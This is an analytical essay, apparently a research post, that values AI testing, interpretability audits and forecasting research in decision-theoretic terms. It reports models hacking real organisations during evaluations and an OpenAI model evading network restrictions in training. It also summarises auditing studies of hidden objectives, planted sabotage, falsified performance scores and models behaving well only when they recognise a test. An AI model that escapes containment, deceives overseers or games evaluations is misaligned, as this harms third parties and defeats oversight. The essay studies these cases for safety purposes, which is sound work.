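None of the values above include the cost of testing. Part of that cost is building secure places to run the tests. OpenAI says that raising the security of its training and testing environments required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Delay also reduces the benefit of systems that turn out to be safe. Suppose the system in the example delivers its benefit evenly over a year, and then a better system replaces it. If testing takes six weeks, the value of the 80% test to a careful decision-maker falls from 0.555 to about 0.46. If the system is useful for only eleven weeks, about the time between OpenAI's September announcement of Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the value falls to about 0.09. The second figure is probably too low, because people can keep using an older model after its successor appears.

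Delay matters more for a system that is probably safe, because a careful decision-maker would otherwise release it at once. If the initial risk is 1%, the 80% test is worth 0.14 before counting delay. If the system has a useful life of one year, a six-week wait reduces that to about 0.04. A short test of moderate quality may then be better than a longer, more accurate one.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Evaluators have to let a model attempt a cyberattack to find out whether it can carry one out, and in 2026 several models attacked real organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main disclosures, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after an outside testing firm misconfigured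 an evaluation and left the model with internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords, and Google disclosed this in September after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Anthropic's figures amount to one breached organisation for every 47,000 runs. That is low, but developers run so many evaluations that rare failures become likely. The rate is also an average over many tests, most of which may have given the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

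The expected loss from testing depends on how much damage an escaped system can do. Suppose every unsafe system in the example escapes during testing and causes a tenth of the harm it would cause after release. The expected loss would then be 0.15, so the 80% test would still be worth about 0.4 to a careful decision-maker. If an escape did as much harm as a release, the expected loss would be 1.5, and she would do better to hold the system back without testing it. What Gans calls lab learning is safer than learning by use only if the system stays in the laboratory.

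Developers have responded by containing their systems more tightly. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training evaded its network restrictions. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The escape therefore also delayed the gathering of safety evidence. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a new system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI has also cut off internet access for models in training.

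Anthropic temporarily suspended some of its tests that gave models internet access. This lowers the risk of another break-in, but the company also learns less about how a model behaves when it can reach real systems. A model may also find it easier to recognise a closed environment as a test. If so, tighter containment would reduce the harm from testing but also lower the detection rate.

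## What interpretability research would be worth

Interpretability research examines an AI model's internal workings, rather than its answers or actions, to infer what it computes. A system that behaves well whenever it detects a test may be less able to disguise the computation behind that behaviour. Existing methods can serve as a second test alongside a behavioural evaluation, and further research may produce a better test. In the illustrative example, a fairly good second test adds about a quarter as much value as the first, but it adds nothing if both tests miss the same systems. Experiments have shown that interpretability can catch some flaws that behavioural tests miss, but they have not shown how often it would do so in practice.

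### Adding a second test

In the example, 855 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones out of 1,000 pass a behavioural evaluation that detects 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A careful decision-maker releases all 865 and gains 0.555 per system tested. Suppose she first audits the internal workings of each system that passed, and the audit catches six of the ten unsafe systems but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. She avoids a loss of 180 and gives up the benefit of about 43 safe systems, so the audit adds about 0.137 per system tested.

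If the audit catches only one of the ten, it avoids a loss of 30, which is less than the 43 it costs. A flag from this audit raises the risk from 1.2% to only 2.3%, still below the 3.2% at which she would hold a system back. She would release the flagged systems anyway, so the audit is worth nothing. It adds value only if it catches more than 14% of the unsafe systems that the evaluation misses.

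### When both tests miss the same systems

An audit's overall detection rate does not determine how much it adds. In every row of this table, the audit catches 30 of the 50 unsafe systems, or 60%.

| Overlap between the two tests | Systems caught, of the 10 that the evaluation misses | Value the audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| The audit catches everything that the evaluation misses | 10 | 0.257 |
| The tests fail independently | 6 | 0.137 |
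| They share some blind spots | 3 | 0.047 |
| The audit catches only what the evaluation also catches | 0 | 0 |

A correlation of about 0.47 between the two tests' misses is enough to make the audit worthless.

Interpretability is most promising where systems recognise the behavioural evaluation. In the previous section, the evaluation became worthless when half of the unsafe systems recognised it, because it then missed 30 of the 50. If the interpretability audit still catches 60% of those 30, adding it is worth 0.45, more than three times as much as before. But the audit and the evaluation can also miss the same flaws. Most interpretability tools record a model's internal activity while it processes a set of prompts, so they may miss a flaw that those prompts never trigger.

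Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, derive a limit on what a second source of evidence can add when the task is to predict a model's decisions. Let D be a record of its past decisions, V its own explanation of them, W the output of an interpretability tool, X a new input and Y the model's decision on that input. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

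Here I is the average amount of information that W gives about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what the model's behaviour and explanations have already revealed, both I and the gain are zero.

They then trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as buying a car only if certain attributes had certain values. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some explained it falsely and some gave no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools, which trace how strongly each attribute affects the decision, raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other well-known tools did not reliably improve accuracy.

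A second test can also make things worse if the developer does not bear all the harm from a mistake. The developer in the earlier example bears a tenth of the harm and accepts a risk of up to 25%. If a system passes the evaluation but the audit flags it, the risk is only 12%, so the developer releases it anyway. If the evaluation flags a system but the audit clears it, the risk falls from 30% to 15%, and the developer releases it. If the audit also catches 60% of the unsafe systems that the evaluation flagged, adding the audit gains the developer 0.04 per system tested and loses society 0.39.

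### What auditors have found

Researchers often test auditing methods with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a flaw and conceal it, and other teams try to find the flaw without knowing what it is. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, the flaw was a hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in how training rewards a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. All four teams were looking for the same flaw in the same model, so this result does not give a detection rate of 75%. Amodei reports that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

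People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Five independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about half the time. The 42% rate is lower, which suggests that the agents tended to fail in the same way, or that Anthropic lost correct findings when combining them. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate may be unrepresentative.

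Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, using four combinations of training methods for each, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The tool that helped most was purely behavioural and raised the success rate to 58% by having a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue.

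Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models that had received the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools can distract an investigator from more productive lines of inquiry.

Two of the planted behaviours show how far internal and behavioural tools overlap. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, ordinary conversation revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into components that researchers can often match to a concept, raised this to 8 of 16, but the better behavioural tools found it in 15 of 16. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's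 researchers. None of the internal tools helped find this, while a behavioural tool found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

An audit's value therefore depends on how good the behavioural evaluation already is. In the example, raising the evaluation's detection rate from 80% to 90% through better prompting would be worth 0.15, slightly more than the audit. After that improvement, the audit would add only 0.047, because fewer unsafe systems would be left for it to catch.

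All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot provide a false-alarm rate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of Anthropic's behavioural audit that included harmless models. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were not. He identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual conversations got lost among thousands of others.

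With so few models, the human auditor's perfect score is statistically consistent with a detection rate as low as 37% or a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also made no particular effort to hide, and the audit did not test interpretability tools. But the design is right for estimating both rates used in the example, if researchers can repeat it with more models and subtler flaws.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that interpretability can reveal something a behavioural test misses. It describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then see which words' patterns are active at any moment, even if the model never writes those words.

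The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive. It never did, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" active in the model before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The model would have passed a behavioural evaluation, which would not have revealed that its good conduct may have depended partly on recognising the test.

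In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model was falsifying a performance score. The falsified file was itself visible, so the lens mainly added evidence of intent. In a third case, researchers had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, even when the code looked unremarkable. Anthropic calls the lens an imperfect tool and gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it. These examples therefore show that the two kinds of test can fail separately, but not how often.

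### How far planted flaws stand in for natural ones

Researchers plant flaws because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts the model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed two misleading variables in the program, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games did not improve the agent's predictions. The result held for two target models and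 three families of agents.

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from what the tools can show. A planted flaw often appears as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word the model is hiding. Something in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour. The tools generally detected both the cause and the behaviour but did not connect them. One tool's output explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that mattered.

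Karvonen and colleagues test how well an agent can predict the effect of a change to a prompt, not how well it can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Anyone with access to the model could make the change and observe the result, whereas interpretability is most useful when no such check exists. They still regard failure on this easier task as a bad sign for the harder one. A model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested may be an exception. It resembles a planted flaw in that the concept that reveals it, "fake", does not have to appear in the prompt.

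Planting a flaw can also make interpretability look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this training often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models from Pando with a gentler method. The more a model's knowledge and conversational ability improved, the more accurately one simple tool, the logit lens, revealed its hidden rule. In a second set of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

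These biases run in opposite directions, so an analyst cannot correct for them by lowering every result by a fixed amount. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools also varied with the method used to train the models, from 22% to 51% for the same 14 behaviours. Planted flaws are therefore useful for comparing tools and finding out whether a tool can work at all, but they do not justify using 60%, or any other particular figure, as the share of naturally unsafe systems that an audit would catch.

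### The value of a better test later

A research programme can fail or finish too late. Before subtracting its cost, its value is

(chance that it produces a working test by a given date) × (value of the test at that date)

The value of extra funding depends on how much it raises the chance of success. Suppose the unit in the example is $1 billion and the audit worth 0.137 arrives in time for ten releases, making it worth about $1.37 billion in total. A grant that raises the chance of having the audit by then from 30% to 40% is worth a tenth of that, or $137 million.

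*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) argues that the first term is too low for the dates that matter. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On his view, interpretability research will probably succeed eventually but may not succeed in time.

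His proposals are meant to close that gap. More research would make the test available sooner, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Restrictions on chip exports to China might give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of that time to wait for the test. He acknowledged that much work remained. Researchers had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

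Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, mainly disputes the second term. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that human researchers will develop a test as good as Amodei hopes. He once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that people who make this argument recognise the weaknesses of behavioural tests but hold interpretability to a lower standard. Models store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the best tools for separating them make errors. A researcher who finds no sign of deception also cannot be sure that she has not missed it, a point emphasised in the discussion under his post.

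Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects no current approach to offer that against a superintelligent system. One reader pointed to a deception detector with a reported accuracy of 95 to 99%. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He says he is not very confident in his forecast of how research will go, especially since AI systems may eventually do much of that research.

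Nanda still values interpretability as a "de-correlated signal" in a portfolio of imperfect tests, the role the 0.137 audit plays in the example. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a later talk from December 2025, he describes how his team gave up trying to understand models completely and turned to methods it can check on today's systems. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. That lowers the first term for an MRI-like test, but a more modest test remains achievable.

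How much this matters depends on the size of the potential loss. The table compares a modest audit (60% detection, 5% false alarms) with a reliable one (95% detection, 1% false alarms). Both audits follow the 80% evaluation and fail independently of it.

| Situation | Value added by the modest audit | Value added by the reliable audit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 30, careful decision-maker | 0.14 | 0.28 |
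| Loss of 356, careful decision-maker | 0 | 0.67 |
| Loss of 356, decision-maker who would release any system that passes the evaluation | 2.1 | 3.4 |

With a loss of 30, a funder should prefer the modest audit unless the reliable one is at least about half as likely to succeed as the modest one, assuming both programmes cost the same and finish at the same time. Nanda's pessimism then reduces the value of interpretability research less than it seems to. With a loss of 356, the figure implied by *The Economics of p(doom)*, a careful decision-maker gains nothing from the modest audit, because systems that pass both tests are still too risky to release, and she needs something close to Amodei's scan.

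The modest audit is valuable again if someone would release the systems anyway. Nanda thinks that if people build superintelligence and cannot rely on earlier AI systems to find better methods, they will have to deploy it without fully reliable safeguards and improve their odds as best they can. His case for a portfolio is therefore strongest if people will not delay deployment.

A careful decision-maker also needs evidence that the audit is reliable. With a loss of 356, the audit must catch more than about 76% of the unsafe systems that pass the evaluation before she can release anything. To establish that with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test it on at least 11 such systems and see it catch all of them. The flaws in those systems would also need to resemble flaws that arise in ordinary training.

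## What AI forecasting research would be worth

Forecasting research tries to produce better predictions about AI, such as how likely it is to cause a catastrophe or when it will match human professionals. A forecast, like an evaluation, is worth something to a decision-maker only if it could change what she does. But many forecasting researchers use "value of information" to mean how far a person expects an answer to move her beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has made the main attempt to score questions about AI this way. Its scores help explain why people disagree about AI risk, but they are a poor guide to which forecasts are worth paying for.

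### Moving beliefs and improving decisions

In the illustrative example, a system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and a careful decision-maker deploys it only if that chance is below 3.2%. Suppose a forecast is equally likely to move her estimate to 1% or 9%. At 1% she deploys and expects to gain 0.69, and at 9% she holds back, so the forecast is worth half of 0.69, or 0.345. A forecast that moves her estimate to 4% or 6% is worth nothing, because she holds back either way.

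To measure the movement in beliefs, let U be the outcome that matters, such as a catastrophe, and C an earlier event that bears on it. If a person's probability of U changes from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The belief-based value of learning whether C happens is the average size of the change:

P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

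Dividing this by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen gives the share of the person's uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. The table shows both measures for the same 5% risk.

| What the forecast does to the 5% estimate | Share of uncertainty removed | Value to a careful decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it to 1% or 9%, equally likely | 9.7% | 0.345 |
| Moves it to 3% or 7%, equally likely | 2.2% | 0.035 |
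| Moves it to 4% or 6%, equally likely | 0.5% | 0 |
| Has a 2% chance of raising it to 80%, and otherwise lowers it to about 3.5% | 21% | 0 |

The forecast in the last row removes twice as much uncertainty as the one in the first, but it is worth nothing to the careful decision-maker, who doesn't deploy regardless of what it shows. It would be worth about 0.48 to someone who deploys unless he hears alarming news, because it would stop him in the 2% of cases where he would expect to lose 23.8.

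### What would change people's minds about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a report published by the institute, looked for events by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and made forecasts.

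The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. During the debate, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why they stayed so far apart. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the debate, which was that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

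Participants estimated how likely each candidate event was and what they would believe if it happened. The researchers calculated what each person should believe if the event did not happen. The table gives the median share of uncertainty that learning whether each event happened would remove.

| Event | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% |
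| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030 | 2.43% | 0 |
| Two major powers fight a declared war lasting at least a year, by 2030 | 2.04% | 0 |
| METR or a similar group finds by 2030 that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more in 2030 | 0.43% | 1.15% |
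| The US government requires testing before deployment, by 2030 | 0 | 0 |

Much of the ranking is uncertain because there were so few participants. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data, the concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance.

The top question for the concerned group might not have an answer until 2070. Two others are about whether respected peers will change their minds. The answers to those two are good predictors of a person's future beliefs, but they do not help a funder decide what to study, because the peers would presumably be reacting to some other discovery.

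Mandatory testing could be useful despite its zeros, because participants reported what they would infer from the whole situation in which an event occurred, not what the event itself would cause. A new testing law might reduce the risk but also indicate that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act, and the two inferences could cancel out.

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much answering each question would bring the two sides together. If Alice's probability of U is a and Bob's is b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). A question's score is their current disagreement minus their expected disagreement after learning the answer, where the expectation uses a compromise between their estimates of P(C). The question about METR scored highest. For the typical pair, its answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

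One reason for the small effect is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it above 1%. The two groups also disagreed mostly about the more distant future. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

Individuals often found some question more informative than the medians suggest. A typical sceptic's best question would remove 9.5% of her uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as equivalent to a question with a 20% chance of raising a 1% estimate to 3.37%, and otherwise lowering it to 0.41%. With the payoffs in the illustrative example, that answer would be worth only 0.009, because 3.37% is barely above the threshold. The forecast that moves an estimate of 5% to either 1% or 9% removes almost the same share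 of uncertainty and is worth nearly 40 times as much. For the concerned group, the equivalent question moves an estimate of 25% to 6.2% or 29.7%, and is worth nothing because both estimates are too high to justify deployment.

The choice of threshold affects which answers matter. At the 0.28% limit from *The Economics of p(doom)*, the median sceptic would go ahead with developing transformative AI and the median concerned participant would not, so settling their disagreement would be valuable. The METR finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate to 1% and reverse her decision, but she thinks the finding has only a 1% chance of occurring. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 25% with the finding and about 23% without it, so that participant would oppose development either way.

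### Finding more informative questions

A second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested whether interviews with experts could produce better questions than those already on public forecasting websites. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name plausible events, at successive dates, that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers from these interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each result would affect their own beliefs.

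McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular ones from the websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The highest score, 6.34%, was for a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. The best popular question, on whether researchers would succeed in aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

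The result depends on eight people, most of them sceptical about AI risk, who made difficult forecasts very quickly. It also shows a weakness of scoring questions by how much their answers would change people's beliefs. Mass deaths would be strong evidence that AI is dangerous, but a decision-maker would want to learn of the danger before they happened.

McCaslin and colleagues recognise that forecasts must be relevant to decisions. They argue that if the final outcome matters for policy, earlier events matter in proportion to how likely they are and how strongly they predict that outcome. This does not follow, because an event can be likely and predictive and still leave the best policy unchanged, as in the illustrative example.

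### How accurate the forecasts have been

Both studies collected their forecasts in 2022 and 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk to the experts' higher ones.

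Superforecasters and experts both underestimated some kinds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

Newer forecasts show the same tendency. The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the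 test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five.

A second case came in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would, by the end of the year, complete 80% of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. These misses all concern tests of ability, so they do not show that experts are equally wrong about how soon AI will change the economy or become dangerous, which may depend on much besides test scores.

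Respondents to the same survey also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Amodei's earliest date for very powerful AI is far sooner, 2026 or 2027.

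Some of this spread arises because people are forecasting different events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools, which is a much narrower event than the arrival of general intelligence. The institute asks when most of its panellists will agree that general intelligence exists, which could be after it arrives.

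But much of the disagreement is real. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. For a funder who gives every expert equal weight, learning which one to trust could remove up to half of that variation. Keeping a record of who has been right could therefore be valuable even if nobody becomes a better forecaster.

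### Choosing when a rule should start

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive could change several decisions. If it seems likely to arrive soon, researchers may drop a ten-year project in favour of work that would be useful within two years, a foundation may spend its money faster, and a government may bring a rule into force earlier.

Suppose a government must decide now when a rule will take effect. Each year that the rule applies before the systems it covers exist costs 1 unit in needless compliance, and each year that the systems exist without the rule costs 4 units in harm. These costs are invented, but the arrival dates are a crude version of the panel's forecast, with a 25% chance that the systems arrive in 2039, a 50% chance that they arrive in 2050, and a 25% chance that they arrive in 2065.

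| Start date | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 12 |
| 2050 | 14.75 |
| 2065 | 56 |

The government should choose 2039, even though the systems will probably arrive later, because each year it starts late causes four times as much loss as each year it starts early. A perfect forecast would reduce the expected loss from 12 to zero, so it is worth 12.

A forecast that showed only whether the systems would arrive in 2039 would be worth 8.25, and one that showed only whether they would arrive in 2065 would be worth 6.5. Each would remove about 54% of the uncertainty, so they would score equally on a measure of belief movement. The first is worth more because it more often keeps the government from starting too early.

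Overconfidence can make such a forecast look far less valuable than it is, as Hammitt and Shlyakhter found with energy demand. An official who gives a 90% chance to 2050 and 5% to each of the other dates would start the rule in 2050 and value a perfect forecast at 2.95. If the true probabilities are those given above, her policy has an expected cost of 14.75. A perfect forecast would save her all of that, so she undervalues it by a factor of five.

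Overconfident forecasters cause the opposite error. Suppose they tell the careful decision-maker in the earlier example that a system's risk is 1% or 9%, when their evidence justifies only 4% or 6%. She deploys after hearing 1% and believes the forecast is worth 0.345 to her. In fact it leaves her 0.12 worse off on average, because half the time she deploys a system with a 4% risk.

The government could also reduce its need for forecasts by writing a rule that takes effect when an evaluation finds a stated capability, instead of on a fixed date. If the evaluation were reliable and everyone could comply immediately, a timeline forecast would be worth nothing to the government, just as cost information was worth nothing to a government that set a carbon tax. If regulators needed three years to hire and train inspectors, forecasts would still be useful, but mainly those covering the next few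 years.

### Whether forecasts change decisions

Critics of forecasting research object that forecasts seldom change what anyone does. A sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study inadvertently gave an example by saying that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". A forecast that moved such a person from one figure to the other would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups but have no effect on policy.

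People often reply that the stakes are so high that even a small chance of improving a decision is worth the cost. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that modest gains in knowledge would save a massive number of lives in expectation, even if they were useful only for planning one to five years ahead. If the unit in the example is $1 billion, the forecast that changes a 5% probability to either 1% or 9% is worth $345 million to a careful decision-maker who uses it. If the forecast cost $2 million, it would pay for itself with a 0.6% chance that she would use it.

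This reply works only for a forecast that could change the decision-maker's choice if she believed it. A forecast that could only move her estimate from 5% to 4% or 6% would not change her choice, so it has no value to her, however likely she is to read it. Counting lives saved also assumes that someone would act dangerously without the forecast.

Forecasters can choose questions with a decision in mind. They can ask a regulator or funder beforehand what estimate would change her plans, and then work on questions that have a real chance of moving her estimate that far. GiveWell does something similar when it estimates how a trial would redirect its grants. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and at what cost, and then asking policymakers whether the answers are useful.

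METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot in which METR and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, if evaluations produced certain hypothetical results. Such forecasts could help a developer decide in advance which results should stop a release.

Forecasts may also become much cheaper, and a cheap forecast can be worth commissioning even if it probably won't change any decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI models now perform about as well as superforecasters on its benchmark. However, a benchmark can score only questions that already have answers, so this result is weak evidence that the models can predict AI risk in 2100, where the concerned and sceptical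 groups disagreed most.

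## Why the date of arrival matters

Information has value only while a decision is still open. In the climate studies, that value falls slowly. A year's delay costs between about $30 million and $250 billion, which is only 0.5 to 2% of the total value in the studies that report one. For AI, a year's delay can remove most of the value, because systems spread quickly, developers cannot recall some releases, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

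### What a year is worth

The table divides each estimate by the number of years of delay that the study compares.

| Study | What arrives sooner | Years of delay | Average value of each year (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yohe, median path | Whether climate sensitivity is high | 25 | 0.03 |
| Yohe, median path | Whether damages are high | 25 | 0.8 |
| Yohe, median path | Whether both are high, if perfectly correlated | 25 | 3.7 |
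| Nordhaus and Popp | All the uncertain quantities | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Harding and colleagues | How well solar geoengineering works | 100 | 43 |
| Hope | The transient response, with half the uncertainty | 10 | 60 |
| Cooke and colleagues | CLARREO's temperature record | 10 | 250 |

The figure for Hope is the difference between Cambridge Judge Business School's reported values for 2020 and 2030, divided by ten. Yohe uses 1990 dollars, Hope uses 2005 dollars and CLARREO uses 2008 dollars. American prices rose by only about half between 1990 and 2005, so inflation explains little of the difference between the studies' figures.

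Hope's total shrinks by about 0.6% for each year of delay and Harding and colleagues' by about 0.5%, while CLARREO's shrinks by about 2%. The difference is likely because the planners in Hope's and Harding's models follow the best policy they can find while they wait, whereas Cooke and colleagues assume that governments do nothing until the satellites confirm the trend.

Peck and Teisberg's later study suggests that a long delay can cost more per year than a short one, so these averages can mislead. If the cost grew with the square of the delay, the first of Yohe's 25 years would account for $0.03 billion of the $19.7 billion for damages, and the last for $1.5 billion. A short delay would then cost very little, but each further year would cost a lot if a programme was already 20 years late.

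Yohe's carbon taxes show why waiting to learn about climate sensitivity costs little. If policymakers learn in 2020 that sensitivity is high, they set a 2030 tax of $23.28 a tonne, almost the same as the $23.26 they would have set if they had known since 1995. If they learn in 2020 that damages are high, they must raise the 2030 tax to $89.48, about $10 more than if they had always known, to make up for past emissions. Each year of delay in learning costs more when mistakes take longer to correct.

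### Waiting while holding back, and waiting while acting

In the illustrative AI example, perfect information is worth 0.95 to a careful decision-maker, who holds the system back until she has it. If the information arrives a year late, she gets the same expected benefit a year later. At a discount rate of 5%, the delay reduces the value of the information by about 0.05.

The same information is worth 1.5 to someone who has already deployed the system, because it would lead them to stop using it if it is unsafe. The faster the harm becomes unavoidable, the more a delay reduces that value. Suppose that a share e^(−kt) of the harm is still avoidable after t years of use. If k is 0.02, half the harm is still avoidable after 35 years, and a year's delay reduces the information's value by 0.03. If k is 1, half the harm is unavoidable after about eight months, and a year's delay reduces the value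 by 0.95.

| Decision-maker | Value if the information arrives now | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the system back, 5% discount rate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Has deployed it, k = 0.02 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| Has deployed it, k = 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Has deployed it, k = 1 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0 |

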